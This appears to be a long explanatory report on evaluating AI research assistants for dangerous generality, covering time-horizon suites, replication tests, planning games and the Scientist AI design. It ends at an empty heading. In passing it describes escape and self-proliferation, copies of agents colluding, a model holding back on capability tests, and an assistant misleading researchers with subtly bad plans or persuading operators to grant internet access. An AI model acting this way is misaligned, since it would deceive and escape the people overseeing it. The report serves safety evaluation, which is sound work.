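# Autonomy and strategic-planning tests as signs of dangerous generality in AI research assistants

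## Research assistants, AI agents and how they are tested

Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend, and keep doing it as they become more capable. Much of the work is reading papers, writing code and running experiments on language models, and AI systems can now do a good deal of it. Some researchers hope to hand over far more to research assistants. In this report, a research assistant is an AI system that does all or part of alignment research, whether it answers questions or runs whole projects. Ideally, these researchers want an assistant that is very skilled at research but has little ability to plan and act dangerously on its own. Three kinds of test might show whether an assistant fits that description: long tasks that it must finish alone, the steps involved in copying itself to other computers, and games that require planning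 ahead.

### From answering questions to running projects

Interpretability research, which tries to explain the computations inside neural networks, already has assistants at several levels of independence. A typical problem is to find which internal parts of a language model lead it to correctly continue "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", and what each part contributes. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) describes how people usually work on such problems. They form a hypothesis, design an experiment to test it, refine the hypothesis and repeat. One analysis tends to take several researchers a long time.

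The simplest assistant only answers a question. Haklay and colleagues built one as a comparison. They ran a fixed set of measurements on one component of a small model and put the results in a prompt, and Claude Opus 4.1, a model from the AI company Anthropic, wrote a description of what the component does in a single pass. Their main system did more of the job. It proposed three to five hypotheses, chose the next measurements and read the results, averaging 14.2 tool calls over 4.5 rounds before it settled on an answer. That is about the scale of one small experiment. The extra freedom bought surprisingly little: on six problems that human experts had already analysed, the two systems matched the experts' explanations about equally well. (The yardstick is shaky, though. Claude seems to have memorised at least one of the published answers.)

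The most autonomous research assistant would take a brief such as "find out how this model represents deception", decide which questions are worth pursuing, drop the dead ends and report back in a month. The system in *Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) comes fairly close. It forms hypotheses, runs experiments with a library of 32 standard methods, checks whether the results hold up, and revises the hypothesis or the experiment if they don't. Humans set the objective and the criteria for judging it. In one project, the system found that a model could pick up unsafe laboratory habits from training data that a filter had passed as entirely safe. The model gave unsafe answers 48.6% of the time after training, up from 20.3% before.

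In related areas of alignment research, AI agents already work for days at a time. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave teams of five agents up to 48 hours to find training methods that reduce a specified fault, such as deception, and gave some larger teams a week. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, had nine agents work on training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. In five days the agents recovered 97% of the performance lost to the weak supervision. Two of the human researchers had recovered 23% after tuning existing methods for seven days.

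Both problems came with a score that the agents could try to improve. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) instead covers the making of new benchmarks, where somebody has to decide what is worth measuring. Humans still played a pivotal part in that work, mostly by coming up with ideas. Chen and colleagues, by contrast, found that starting their agents from an experienced researcher's idea did not improve the results. The two findings are probably compatible, because in Chen's experiments people had already chosen the benchmarks before any agent started.

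A laboratory can move along this range over time. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) outlines a research programme in which each generation of agents helps to align the next, and humans delegate more of the work each time.

### Models, agents and scaffolds

Strictly speaking, a model is only the trained network, which turns an input into an output and then does nothing until the next input arrives. An agent is a model run in a loop, in which it chooses an action, sees the result and continues towards a goal. The scaffold is the software that runs the loop and gives the model its tools and memory. When Haklay and colleagues' agent needed a measurement, it wrote out the name of a tool and the inputs, and an outside program ran the tool and returned the result.

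Scaffolds can provide much of an agent's ability to work for long periods. Chen and colleagues ran agents for 48 hours, but the agents never had all of that research in context at once. Each attempt began in a fresh session, with a memory file recording what the agent had already tried and how it had scored.

The same model can sit at both ends of the range. Haklay's one-pass interpreter and experimenting agent were both Claude Opus 4.1, but the agent ran in a loop. A laboratory that watches its assistant answer questions learns only what the model does in that scaffold, and an engineer can replace a scaffold much faster than anyone can train a new model.

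A capability evaluation tests what a system can do, as distinct from what it tends to do without being asked. Scores on such tests are hard to interpret alone, so testers often compare them with a human baseline, which is the time or score that skilled people achieve on the same task. HCAST, a well-known suite, contains 189 tasks in software, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning. *Think Fast* (2026) explains that the human time for an HCAST task is the geometric mean of the times people took in successful attempts, or a forecast by the task's author if nobody succeeded.

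Comparisons with human baselines can put the humans at a disadvantage. Chen and colleagues compared their agents with 28 experienced researchers, who did worse. But the researchers had at most eight hours and no chance to try an idea and improve it, while the agents' best result was chosen from roughly 150 scored methods. Chen and colleagues do not treat it as a direct comparison.

### One test from instructions to score

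Tan, He and colleagues (2026), in *SAEScientist-Bench*, built a test of interpretability agents that is small enough to follow all the way through. The model under study is Gemma-2-9B-IT, an open language model from Google. As Gemma processes a text, it holds a long list of numbers for each word or word fragment, its hidden state $h$. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites this list as a sum of a few "features" from a large dictionary:

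$$h \approx b + \sum_f z_f d_f$$

Here $b$ is a constant, $d_f$ is the direction of feature $f$, and $z_f$ is how strongly the feature is active. Nearly all the $z_f$ are zero at any moment. Many features correspond to something a person would recognise; for example, one responds to Portuguese.

The agent's instructions describe the concept ("Portuguese") and identify the model, the layer and the dictionary. The agent must submit the number of the feature, out of the dictionary's 131,072, that best represents the concept. It has no internet access, but it has a tool that accepts up to 64 texts at a time and returns either the most active features or readings for particular candidates. There is no step limit, so the agent also decides when to stop.

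Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, wrote a Portuguese sentence about buying fruit at the market, its English and Spanish translations, and an English sentence about Portugal. This is a sensible design because a feature for Portuguese should respond only to the first text. Its candidate feature did so, with values of 26.33 on the Portuguese, 1.80 on the Spanish and zero on both English texts.

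After the agent submits, a separate program scores the feature on texts that the agent never saw. It also has a reference feature, which a human expert chose. The first part of the score asks how prominent the submitted feature is when Gemma processes Portuguese. If $r_f$ is the feature's average position in the dictionary, ordered by activity, and $r_{exp}$ is the expert feature's position, then

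$$\text{Rank} = 100 \times \frac{2r_{exp}}{r_f + r_{exp}}$$

so that matching the expert earns 100. The second part, Activation, measures how cleanly the feature separates Portuguese texts from decoys and unrelated texts, on a scale where guessing earns zero and perfect separation earns 100. For the third, Steering, the program adds the feature's direction to Gemma's hidden state while Gemma writes, and another model rates from 0 to 4 how far the output has shifted towards Portuguese. The program subtracts the rating of the better of two controls, one with no intervention and one with a random direction, and rescales the difference to 100. The overall score is the plain average of the three.

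Kimi K3 found the same feature as the expert and scored 95.0 on this task, while Claude Opus 5 scored 13.9. Claude Opus 5's own test texts provided evidence against the feature it submitted, which was more active on an English sentence (4.50) than on the Portuguese original (3.81). Its Rank score of 0.08 implies an average position roughly 2,500 times further down the dictionary than the expert's feature.

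Over all 20 concepts, with three runs each, Opus 5 came second with 65.41, just behind Kimi K3's 65.82. The expert features scored 85.56. One run of one task is a poor guide to an agent's ability. The scores also measure agents rather than bare models, since Tan and colleagues ran two of the OpenAI models in one commercial scaffold and all the other models in a different one. The human baseline is an expert's answer with no completion time given, so the scores can't be used to work out how many hours of human labour an agent could replace.

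### Where the dangerous-capability tests came from

A test like Tan's measures whether an assistant is useful. The proposal to test systematically for abilities that could cause a catastrophe took shape in *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023), which argued that developers should look for such abilities before training or releasing a model. The research group included people from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities. By "extreme" they meant harm on the order of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars, or comparable disruption to society. They separated dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model could do such harm, from alignment evaluations, which test whether it would. They proposed treating a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that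 someone misuses it or that its goals are bad.

Their list of nine dangerous capabilities includes long-horizon planning, political strategy, building new AI systems and "self-proliferation", which covers escaping, earning money and running further AI systems on purchased computers. ARC Evals, the evaluations team at the Alignment Research Center, had already tested GPT-4 and Claude for self-proliferation before their wider release, and published its first note on the work on 17 March 2023. Later that year, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) described the team's approach in detail in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*. They tested whether agents could acquire resources, copy themselves and adapt to unfamiliar challenges, because a system that could do all three might have effects that are very hard to foresee.

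ARC Evals is now METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research). Beth Barnes, formerly of OpenAI and DeepMind, started the group in 2022, and it announced in September 2023 that it would become an independent organisation, according to Business Standard. METR is funded by donations and takes no money from AI companies, although they give it free use of their models.

The UK's AI Security Institute is the other body whose tests come up often. It began as the Frontier AI Taskforce and launched as the AI Safety Institute at the Bletchley Park summit in 2023. The government renamed it in February 2025, according to techUK's *The UK's AI Security Institute's Research Agenda* (2025). It is part of a government department, has £66 million a year and gets access to leading models before release. It also publishes Inspect, a free software framework for running evaluations.

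These two organisations developed many of the existing tests of long tasks and replication. Long-task suites give an agent jobs that would take a skilled person from a minute to many hours. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), from METR, proposed human working time as the unit of measurement because it had become unclear what ordinary benchmark scores meant in practice. An agent's "time horizon" is the length of task it is expected to complete half the time.

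Replication tests measure whether a system can obtain resources, copy itself to new computers and keep the copies running without human help. The AI Security Institute built *RepliBench* to give early warning of this ability, because such an escape could be especially hard to reverse.

Shevlane and colleagues wanted to know whether a model could adapt its plans to unexpected obstacles or adversaries in new settings without much trial and error. Games can help test this because they can provide an unfamiliar setting and a clear result, and some also provide an opponent. One early example from Google DeepMind was "Make-me-say", in which a model must steer an unsuspecting person into saying a chosen word. A recent example is ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based environments without instructions, where the agent has to work out both the goal and how to reach it. According to *Rethinking the Evaluation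 of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026), the scoring compares the number of actions the agent needs with a human baseline.

### A laboratory with an assistant it believes to be narrow

Suppose a laboratory has an assistant that does well at interpretability tasks like Tan's. The laboratory believes the assistant is narrow, with little competence outside its research. It wants to know what results would show that this is wrong, and in particular whether the assistant has dangerous generality, which means competence across many domains combined with enough skill at acting alone to pursue harmful goals in the world.

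More interpretability tests won't show whether an assistant is narrow or dangerously general, because both kinds could pass them. Tan and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.80 between scores on their benchmark and a general index of model ability, which is slight evidence that the two kinds of ability occur together. But every agent they tested ran on a general-purpose model, so we can't infer much from the correlation about a model deliberately trained as a specialist.

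Shevlane and colleagues singled out coding assistants for AI researchers as a case where even internal use might call for dangerous-capability testing first. So the laboratory has to test the assistant on tasks outside its normal job, with a better scaffold than the one it usually runs in, and decide beforehand which scores would change how it uses the assistant.

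## What makes broad ability dangerous

Broad ability is dangerous only in combination with other properties, such as the ability to plan. An encyclopedia covers more subjects than any person, and a chess program can out-plan every human at chess, but both are harmless. People often use words such as "general" and "agentic" without distinguishing these properties, and the laboratory can't choose its tests until it knows which ones it is looking for.

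### Four properties and a definition

Breadth of competence is the range of domains in which a system performs well. Agentic skill is the ability to plan, act, correct errors and acquire resources over many steps without human direction. A goal-directed system favours some outcomes over others and acts accordingly. Access to the world is the set of actions a system can take, which may include running code and spending money or be limited to printing text.

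A system has dangerous generality if it is competent in enough domains and has enough agentic skill to pursue a seriously harmful goal without human direction, assuming it had such a goal and whatever access it could realistically obtain.

Only the two abilities are required. The goal and the access are assumed, because people can change them in minutes. A user can type a new goal and an engineer can hand over a password, but nobody can add or remove skill in chemistry that quickly. Shevlane and colleagues likewise assumed the harmful goal in their standard for a highly dangerous model. Whether a system tends to pursue such goals is a separate question.

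The range of abilities that makes a system dangerous depends on the harm. To empty strangers' bank accounts, a system needs some skill at hacking, moving money and avoiding detection. An assistant that excelled at ten sciences but lacked all three of these skills would not be dangerous in this way.

### Three pillars of agency

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes agency as resting on three pillars, each a matter of degree. Intelligence is the ability to acquire and use knowledge. Affordances are the actions open to a system; a person with locked-in syndrome has none, no matter how intelligent they are. Goal-directedness means preferring one outcome to another when nothing else distinguishes them. By this standard, a classifier that learns accurate probabilities has no goal, but one that artificially gives double weight to one category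 has a preference.

Affordances correspond to what this section calls access. Intelligence includes both breadth and agentic skill. Testers need to distinguish the two, because an exam in twenty subjects measures breadth, while a week-long project mostly measures agentic skill.

Bengio and colleagues hold that a system needs all three pillars to pose the dangers they describe, so removing any one would prevent most kinds of loss of control. In a newer overview, *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) say only that removing a pillar "substantially reduces" the risks. The softer wording is probably right, because a system with a lot of one pillar may be able to get more of another. For example, a persuasive system on a sealed-off computer might talk its operators into giving it an internet connection. *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a short critical post on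 the forum LessWrong, goes further, claiming that enough intelligence leads trivially to the other two pillars. That seems too strong for goals, since a weather model doesn't develop preferences about the weather as its forecasts improve.

### A scientist without goals

Bengio's group wants to keep AI's intelligence, limit its means of acting and remove its goals. The resulting "Scientist AI" would explain observations and answer questions but not act. LawZero, the organisation behind it, is still building the system, so the case for its safety is so far mostly theoretical.

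Scientist AI is built around the Predictor, a network that receives a statement and returns the probability that it is true. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030", with the output 0.05. Ordinary language models learn to imitate their training text, including text written to persuade, boast or lie. To avoid this, the designers would rewrite most of the training data so that "X" becomes "this person wrote X on this date", which is true whether or not X is. The Predictor then has to estimate the probability that X is true. If the internet filled up with claims that the Earth is flat, the Predictor would learn about the people making them without necessarily assigning those claims a higher probability.

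In symbols, training pushes the Predictor's answer $Q(y \mid x)$, its probability for statement $y$ in context $x$, towards

$$P_n(y \mid x) = P_0(y \mid x, D_n)$$

where $D_n$ is a fixed dataset and $P_0$ is a prior that favours simpler explanations. The effects of releasing a prediction never feed back into that training run. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, call this consequence-invariance. Without it, training might reward a system for making the world easier to predict. LawZero compares this to a Brazilian footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose the World Cup and then throws the game.

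A perfectly honest Predictor could still help a poisoner. Before releasing an answer, the surrounding scaffold therefore asks the Predictor for two more numbers: the probability $p_1$ of some specified harm if the answer goes out, and the probability $p_0$ if it doesn't. The scaffold withholds the answer when

$$\log\frac{p_1}{1-p_1} - \log\frac{p_0}{1-p_0} > \alpha$$

with the threshold $\alpha$ set in advance. In a toy example from LawZero, a user asks whether a procedure would yield at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor puts the chance at 55%, and the chance that revealing this figure causes harm at 30%, so the user gets no number. If the risk without the answer were 1%, the left-hand side would be about 3.7.

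The 2026 paper also proves a bound on the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor:

$$\Pr(\text{dangerous}) \le C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}$$

If all possible Predictors are sorted into groups by how well they meet the training objective, $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest proportion of dangerous ones in any group, with each Predictor weighted by its chance of arising from random initialisation. $C_{\text{bad}}$ is the factor by which training could raise that proportion. If $R_{\text{shell}}$ were one in a billion and $C_{\text{bad}}$ were a thousand, the chance of training producing a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million.

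These figures are only illustrative. Bengio and colleagues give theoretical reasons for expecting both factors to be small. To cause the kind of harm they have in mind, a Predictor would have to underestimate danger in a coordinated way across many questions, and accidental errors are rarely coordinated. Multiplying the factors is easy, but it is difficult to show that training doesn't happen to favour dangerous networks. Training is a powerful search through possible networks, and intuitions about random networks are a weak guide to what a very capable trained one will be like.

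The guarantee also leaves out misuse by humans, agentic scaffolds built on the Predictor, and interactions between several Predictors. These exclusions cover much of what a laboratory wants from a research assistant, such as choosing experiments, running them and responding to the results. In the 2025 design, a separate generator proposes the experiments most likely to decide between competing theories, and humans carry them out or simulate them. *AI Safety* (2026) describes a more autonomous system, an agent whose scaffold receives a goal, makes a plan and proposes an action, such as installing a software patch, for the Predictor to check.

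*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) calls the approach an architectural bet that growing capability should go into explanation instead of open-ended action. Critics doubt that the explanation would be good enough. According to *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a system that never acts can't discover what causes what, because the same correlations can fit several causal explanations. A commenter replied that some causal assumptions are easy to come by, such as that causes precede effects and that people are usually right when they describe causes. A better reply is that the training data would include the results of medical studies and other experiments, so the Predictor could learn from interventions people had made.

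The post's practical objection is harder to answer, because a scientist that can't seek out information will tend to work more slowly. The post predicts that Scientist AI will stay behind agentic rivals. Results from alignment research are mixed. Haklay and colleagues' agent gained little from choosing its own measurements, but Chen and colleagues' agents benefited from trying many methods and keeping the best, which a system that only answers questions can't do by itself.

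### Hard cases

A chess engine is goal-directed in Bengio's sense, because it prefers winning to losing, and it plans many moves ahead. It lacks dangerous generality because it can plan only chess moves. *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, a page on the AI risk website If Anyone Builds It, makes a similar contrast between people and the chess computer Deep Blue. The best chess programs beat every human, but people can learn to solve far more kinds of problems. Cicero, Meta's program for the negotiation game Diplomacy, is a less reassuring example of a narrow strategist, because it played partly by persuading people.

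Theorem provers look more like general planners. A prover searches for a chain of steps from axioms to a conclusion and corrects errors by backing out of dead ends. Bengio and colleagues treat planning as a special kind of reasoning, and both as a search for a good solution among very many, which supports the comparison. But a proof checker can immediately verify whether a step is valid, and nobody changes the axioms partway through. A dedicated prover therefore shows little of the skill that an agent needs when information is unreliable and other people are working against it. A general language model might produce the same proof, so a tester couldn't tell from the proof alone which kind of system wrote it and would have to try the system on something other than mathematics.

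A broad question-answering system takes no actions and may forget each question before the next. Forgetting offers little protection, because a scaffold can supply memory, as it did for Chen and colleagues' agents. Bengio's group concedes that its own design, the Scientist AI, would become part of an agent if a program repeatedly queried it about what an agent would do next, carried out the answer and fed back the result. A question-answering system may therefore lack dangerous generality on its own but acquire it with a new scaffold.

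Now suppose that the laboratory runs 1,000 agents built from one model. If each has a 0.5% chance of breaking into a certain computer, and their attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

$$1 - 0.995^{1000} \approx 99.3\%$$

The true figure would be lower, because copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, and hundreds of failed break-ins would attract attention. Still, a test of a single agent could badly understate what the team can do. Agents can also divide a job that is too large for any one of them. Bengio and colleagues worry about collusion between narrow agents with complementary skills, and consider it especially natural between copies of one system that share the same goals. A team that combines a good programmer with a good persuader may be broader than either agent alone, though a thousand copies of one narrow assistant are hardly broader than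 a single copy.

Harm would come from the whole running system, including its tools, its permissions and the number of copies, so dangerous generality is strictly a property of that system. A model is dangerously general only in a derived sense, if someone could build such a system around it with modest effort. The laboratory should therefore test the team of assistants it actually runs, at full size and with its real permissions. It should also test the model in the best scaffold it can find, since a thief or an ambitious colleague would use the best one available. The first test matters more for deciding what the assistant may do, and the second for deciding how closely to guard the model.

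### Measuring breadth

Counting the domains in which a system does well is an unreliable way to measure its breadth. The total depends on how the tester divides the domains, and a system can look narrow merely because the law questions were harder than the biology questions.

José Hernández-Orallo and co-authors proposed a metric that puts difficulty first, and *On the Measure of a Model* (2025) builds on their approach. Let $\psi(h)$ be the proportion of tasks of difficulty $h$ that a system completes. Difficulty can be human working time, or anything else that rises with the resources a task requires. The area under the curve is the system's capability:

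$$\Psi = \int \psi(h)\, dh$$

The spread measures how far the curve departs from a clean step, in which the system completes everything up to some difficulty and nothing beyond it:

$$S = \sqrt{2\int h\,\psi(h)\,dh - \Psi^2}$$

Generality is $1/S$. It is infinite for a clean step, and it falls when a system completes difficult tasks while failing easy ones.

Suppose that difficulty runs evenly from 0 to 10, and that at every level half the tasks are alignment research and half are other work. System A completes every task up to difficulty 5 and none above. System B completes all the research tasks and no others. Both complete half of the tasks and have a capability of 5. For A, the integral of $h\psi(h)$ is 12.5, so the spread is $\sqrt{25-25}=0$. For B, $\psi(h)$ is ½ throughout and the integral is 25, so the spread is $\sqrt{50-25}=5$. A more realistic assistant, C, might complete research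 tasks up to difficulty 8 and other tasks up to 2.

| System | Research tasks completed | Other tasks completed | Average success | Spread | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | up to 5 | up to 5 | 50% | 0 | infinite |
| B | up to 10 | none | 50% | 5 | 0.20 |
| C | up to 8 | up to 2 | 50% | 3 | 0.33 |

A moderate all-rounder and a brilliant specialist can have the same average score. Systems with the same generality can also differ in capability. *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* (2018) points out that a system that is perfect up to difficulty 5 and one that is perfect up to difficulty 2 both have infinite generality. The laboratory therefore needs both the average and the generality, and it should worry most if capability rises while spread stays low.

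Even together, the two numbers don't show which domains the system has mastered. A system that completed a random half of the tasks of each kind would have the same curve as B. And if the test contains only software tasks, a perfect step is no evidence of competence at fraud or persuasion.

For safety, the choice of domains matters more than their number. Bengio and colleagues suggest training narrow systems on synthetic data from a carefully chosen field, leaving out expertise such as hacking and persuasion, so that a narrow system could not escape human control by itself. Alignment research fits this strategy poorly, because they list programming and AI research among the skills that would make an uncontrolled AI dangerous. They add that a narrow agent might find a way to create more capable versions of itself, which would be much harder for a specialist in protein structure than for one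 in alignment research.

### From a test result to a danger

The argument for treating autonomy and planning tests as warning signs has four steps:

1. An AI system needs agentic skills to do serious harm on its own.
2. These skills carry over from one domain to another.
3. Tests can detect them.
4. A broad system that has them is therefore hazardous.

The first step rests on the claim that large harms take more planning and persistence than small ones. Bengio and colleagues expect any AI plan for taking control from humans to be complex and to stretch over a long time. People would also be trying to stop it, so the system would have to recover from setbacks to succeed. By contrast, Fornasiere and colleagues observe that coding agents already do harm through simple mistakes. An agent with the right permissions could delete a company's records without any plan, but it would not then work around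 the people trying to restore them.

The most awkward objection is that a system that takes no actions can still write a plan for others to carry out. In the LessWrong post's example, someone asks how to cure cancer, and one step in the answer is to build an AI agent to do it. Bengio's group accepts much of this, acknowledging that users could ask for a weapon design and that even an honest answer affects the world by informing people's decisions. The group also warns in the 2025 paper that requests for action plans could bring back the risks of goal-seeking, because picking the plans most likely to work resembles the reward maximisation the design is meant to avoid.

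A defender of the first step can reply that it concerns harm a system does on its own. If a criminal supplies the persistence and the money, this is misuse, and a test of dangerous knowledge is a better warning than a test of autonomy. This reply is weaker when the system misleads honest users. Suppose a laboratory's staff follow their assistant's research advice for a year. They provide the computers, carry out the experiments and fix whatever breaks, while the assistant provides only the plan. To mislead them with a subtly bad plan, the assistant needs strategic skill and a persuasive manner, but it never has to operate a server. A poor result in a replication test would therefore offer little reassurance. A planning test would be more relevant, if it also covered persuasion.

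Agentic skills are likely to carry over to new domains because keeping notes, checking a result before relying on it and dropping a failed approach are useful in nearly any project. Bengio and colleagues also argue that AI systems learn better from exposure to many domains, and that a generalist may combine its knowledge into abilities that nobody trained it to have. Transfer is much more plausible for systems that are already broad, because planning skill is of little use without knowledge of the domain. Chess engines plan superbly but are no good at business because they contain no information about it, whereas a language model does. How well a given agent keeps its skill on unfamiliar work has to be tested.

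If the second step were false, the laboratory's assistant could be excellent at month-long research projects and useless at crime, as supporters of narrow assistants hope. But success or failure on software tasks would then not predict its ability at fraud or persuasion, and testers would have to examine each domain separately.

Testers can show that an agent has an ability more easily than they can show that it lacks one. If an agent completes a difficult new task unaided, it has the ability to do so, unless it had memorised the answer or the scaffold did the planning. If it fails, it may still have the ability, because the tester may have used bad prompts or poor tools, or the model may have held back. Bengio and colleagues say that current methods for evaluating capability can detect deceptive behaviour but can't certify its absence. The same holds for agentic skill. They also doubt that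 anyone can list the strategies of an AI far more capable than humans, just as nobody can predict the moves of a superhuman chess program.

Testers don't need the whole list, though, because most routes to serious autonomous harm require the same few abilities: getting money, getting computers and carrying on after something goes wrong. If an agent can't set up a server even when testers have tried hard to help it succeed, it probably can't carry out a larger scheme that depends on one. This argument works well for weak systems. Once an agent passes the tests of those basic steps, the tests can show that it is capable but no longer give much reassurance.

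Bengio's group could object to the fourth step that a broad and skilled system with no goals has no reason to use its skills, which is the idea behind Scientist AI. But Fornasiere and colleagues still want to restrict and regulate access to Scientist AI because people could misuse it, and they note that a language model easily acquires goals from a scaffold or further training. A capable system can therefore be a hazard before anyone gives it a bad goal. A research assistant is also likely to have more access than most systems, because it needs computing power, permission to run code, and often an internet connection.

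The weak point of the fourth step is the level of skill it assumes. Carrying a research project through a working day and hiding from a security team for a year both take agentic skills, but only an agent that could do the second could get far with a harmful plan that people were trying to stop.

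## Long task suites and the time horizon

Long-task suites are the most direct attempt so far to quantify agentic skill. METR's suite consists of software tasks that take people from a second to more than a day. METR uses the results to calculate an agent's time horizon, the length of task the agent is expected to complete half the time.

### From tasks to a curve

The suite METR introduced in January 2026 has 228 tasks: 157 from HCAST, 66 very short tasks that METR wrote for the suite, and five optimisation problems from RE-Bench, a benchmark of machine-learning research. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives examples from across the range. The shortest include factual questions about a programming language's syntax. One eight-hour task is to speed up a program that tests trading strategies, by writing code for graphics chips, without changing what the program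 does. One of the longest, at about 30 hours, is to repair the control software of a four-wheeled robot whose wheels slip. Every task comes with complete instructions and a program that scores the result.

To time the tasks, METR hires programmers, machine-learning engineers and security specialists with about five years' experience on average. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, they generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents and work as fast as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so a task that takes one person two hours and another eight counts as four hours long, rather than the five hours given by the arithmetic mean. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) note in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that 29% of the tasks have no usable human time, and METR relies on an expert's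 estimate for those.

METR then chooses a scaffold for the model, using a small set of practice tasks, and runs the agent six times on each task in the suite. Each run ends in a pass or a fail, after staff have checked for cheating. The last step is to fit a curve to the results:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = b\,(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)$$

Here $t$ is the human time for a task and $p$ is the agent's chance of completing it. The left-hand side is the natural logarithm of the odds of success. The slope $b$ is how much this logarithm falls each time the task doubles in length. When $t = h$, the right-hand side is zero and $p$ is 50%, so $h$ is the time horizon. METR picks the $h$ and $b$ that make the agent's actual passes and failures most likely. Each task counts for less if it has similar tasks in the suite, so a family of 16 related tasks has only four times the weight of a single unrelated task.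 To estimate the margin of error, METR repeats the fit many times on randomly redrawn families, tasks and attempts.

Rearranging the formula gives the length of task at which the agent succeeds with any chosen probability:

$$t_p = h \times 2^{-\frac{1}{b}\log\frac{p}{1-p}}$$

For example, an agent might have a 16-hour horizon at 50% success and a slope of 0.6 (an invented figure). At 80% success the odds are 4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.39. Dividing by 0.6 gives 2.3, so the 80% horizon is 16 hours halved 2.3 times, or about 3.2 hours. At 99% success the odds are 99 to 1, and the same calculation gives 7.7 halvings and a horizon of about five minutes. This agent could do two days' work half the time but would be almost fully dependable only on very small jobs.

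METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because it has too few tasks to measure them. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) estimates that this would require about 300 highly varied tasks for each range of lengths. The tasks would also have to be almost flawless, because if 2% were broken, no agent could reach 99%, and every model's 99% horizon would come out as zero.

Agents also fail easy tasks more often than a logistic curve allows for, which can raise the estimated time horizon. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes an experiment in which a researcher took the data for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and changed every failure on a task shorter than 15 minutes into a success. The model's horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because the easy failures had flattened the curve and moved the point where it crosses 50% to longer tasks.

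There is no deep reason for the curve to be logistic. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), which applied METR's method to a collection of mathematical problems, treats it as a convenient form that does not explain how an agent's reasoning breaks down. Perhaps an agent simply has the same chance of going irretrievably wrong in every hour's worth of work. Success would then halve with each additional 16 hours. On the Project Euler data, the two assumptions ranked models in much the same order and gave horizons of similar size. Away from the horizon, though, they come apart:

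| Human time for the task | Success, logistic curve | Success, constant failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 99% | 99.6% |
| 3.2 hours | 80% | 87% |
| 16 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 32 hours | 35% | 25% |
| 160 hours | 12% | 0.1% |

The bottom row matters most for safety. A laboratory should be much more worried by a 12% chance that its assistant could complete a month-long scheme than by a one-in-a-thousand chance, especially if it runs hundreds of copies. The January suite can't show which estimate is closer to the truth, because none of its tasks takes longer than about 30 hours.

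### What a 16-hour horizon means

An agent with a 16-hour horizon may run for less than 16 hours, because agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent can also run for a long time without having a long horizon. Chen and colleagues' agents worked for 48 hours, but in a series of fresh attempts.

"Half the time" could mean that the agent has an even chance on every task of that length, or that it always completes half of them and never completes the rest. METR found something in between for OpenAI's GPT-5, whose horizon was then a little over two hours. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the remainder. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 models. If attempts at a task were independent, about 60% of the sets of repeated runs should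 have been all passes or all failures, but 83% were.

If an agent had an even chance of completing a task on each try, six tries would produce at least one success 98% of the time. But six tries would have helped GPT-5 with only about a third of the tasks. A harmful project near an agent's horizon may therefore be one it can do on request or one it can't do at all.

The figure also applies only to work like the suite's tasks, which are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR has measured horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in a real kitchen is about two minutes.

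Even within AI research, real jobs are harder for agents than benchmark tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. Under METR's formula, these figures give a horizon of roughly two hours at 50% success and 16 minutes at 80%. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, also arrives at 16 minutes for OpenAI, and at nine for Google. Some of the gap between these horizons and the benchmark ones comes from how human time is defined. METR's contractors are new to each project, and Naam reports an estimate that an expert in the field could be up to ten times faster, so the same task may count as much longer when contractors are timed. But Naam puts the gap at more than thirtyfold at 80% success, so much of it must come from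 the work itself, which is messier than a benchmark.

Finally, the hours have to belong to one task. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems would keep one person busy for 1,000 hours, but a thousand people could finish them in an hour, because no problem depends on the answer to another. METR counts this as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. An agent with a one-hour horizon would solve about half of the problems, and a mistake in one would not affect the others. In debugging a complicated system, however, each repair exposes new faults that make sense only to someone who remembers what has already failed, and an early misunderstanding can spoil weeks of later work.

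The time horizon is relevant mainly to harms that require one long task, such as gaining a company's trust over a year in order to rob it. Sending fraudulent messages to a million people is a short task repeated a million times, and an agent with a modest horizon could do a lot of it.

### The results up to November 2026

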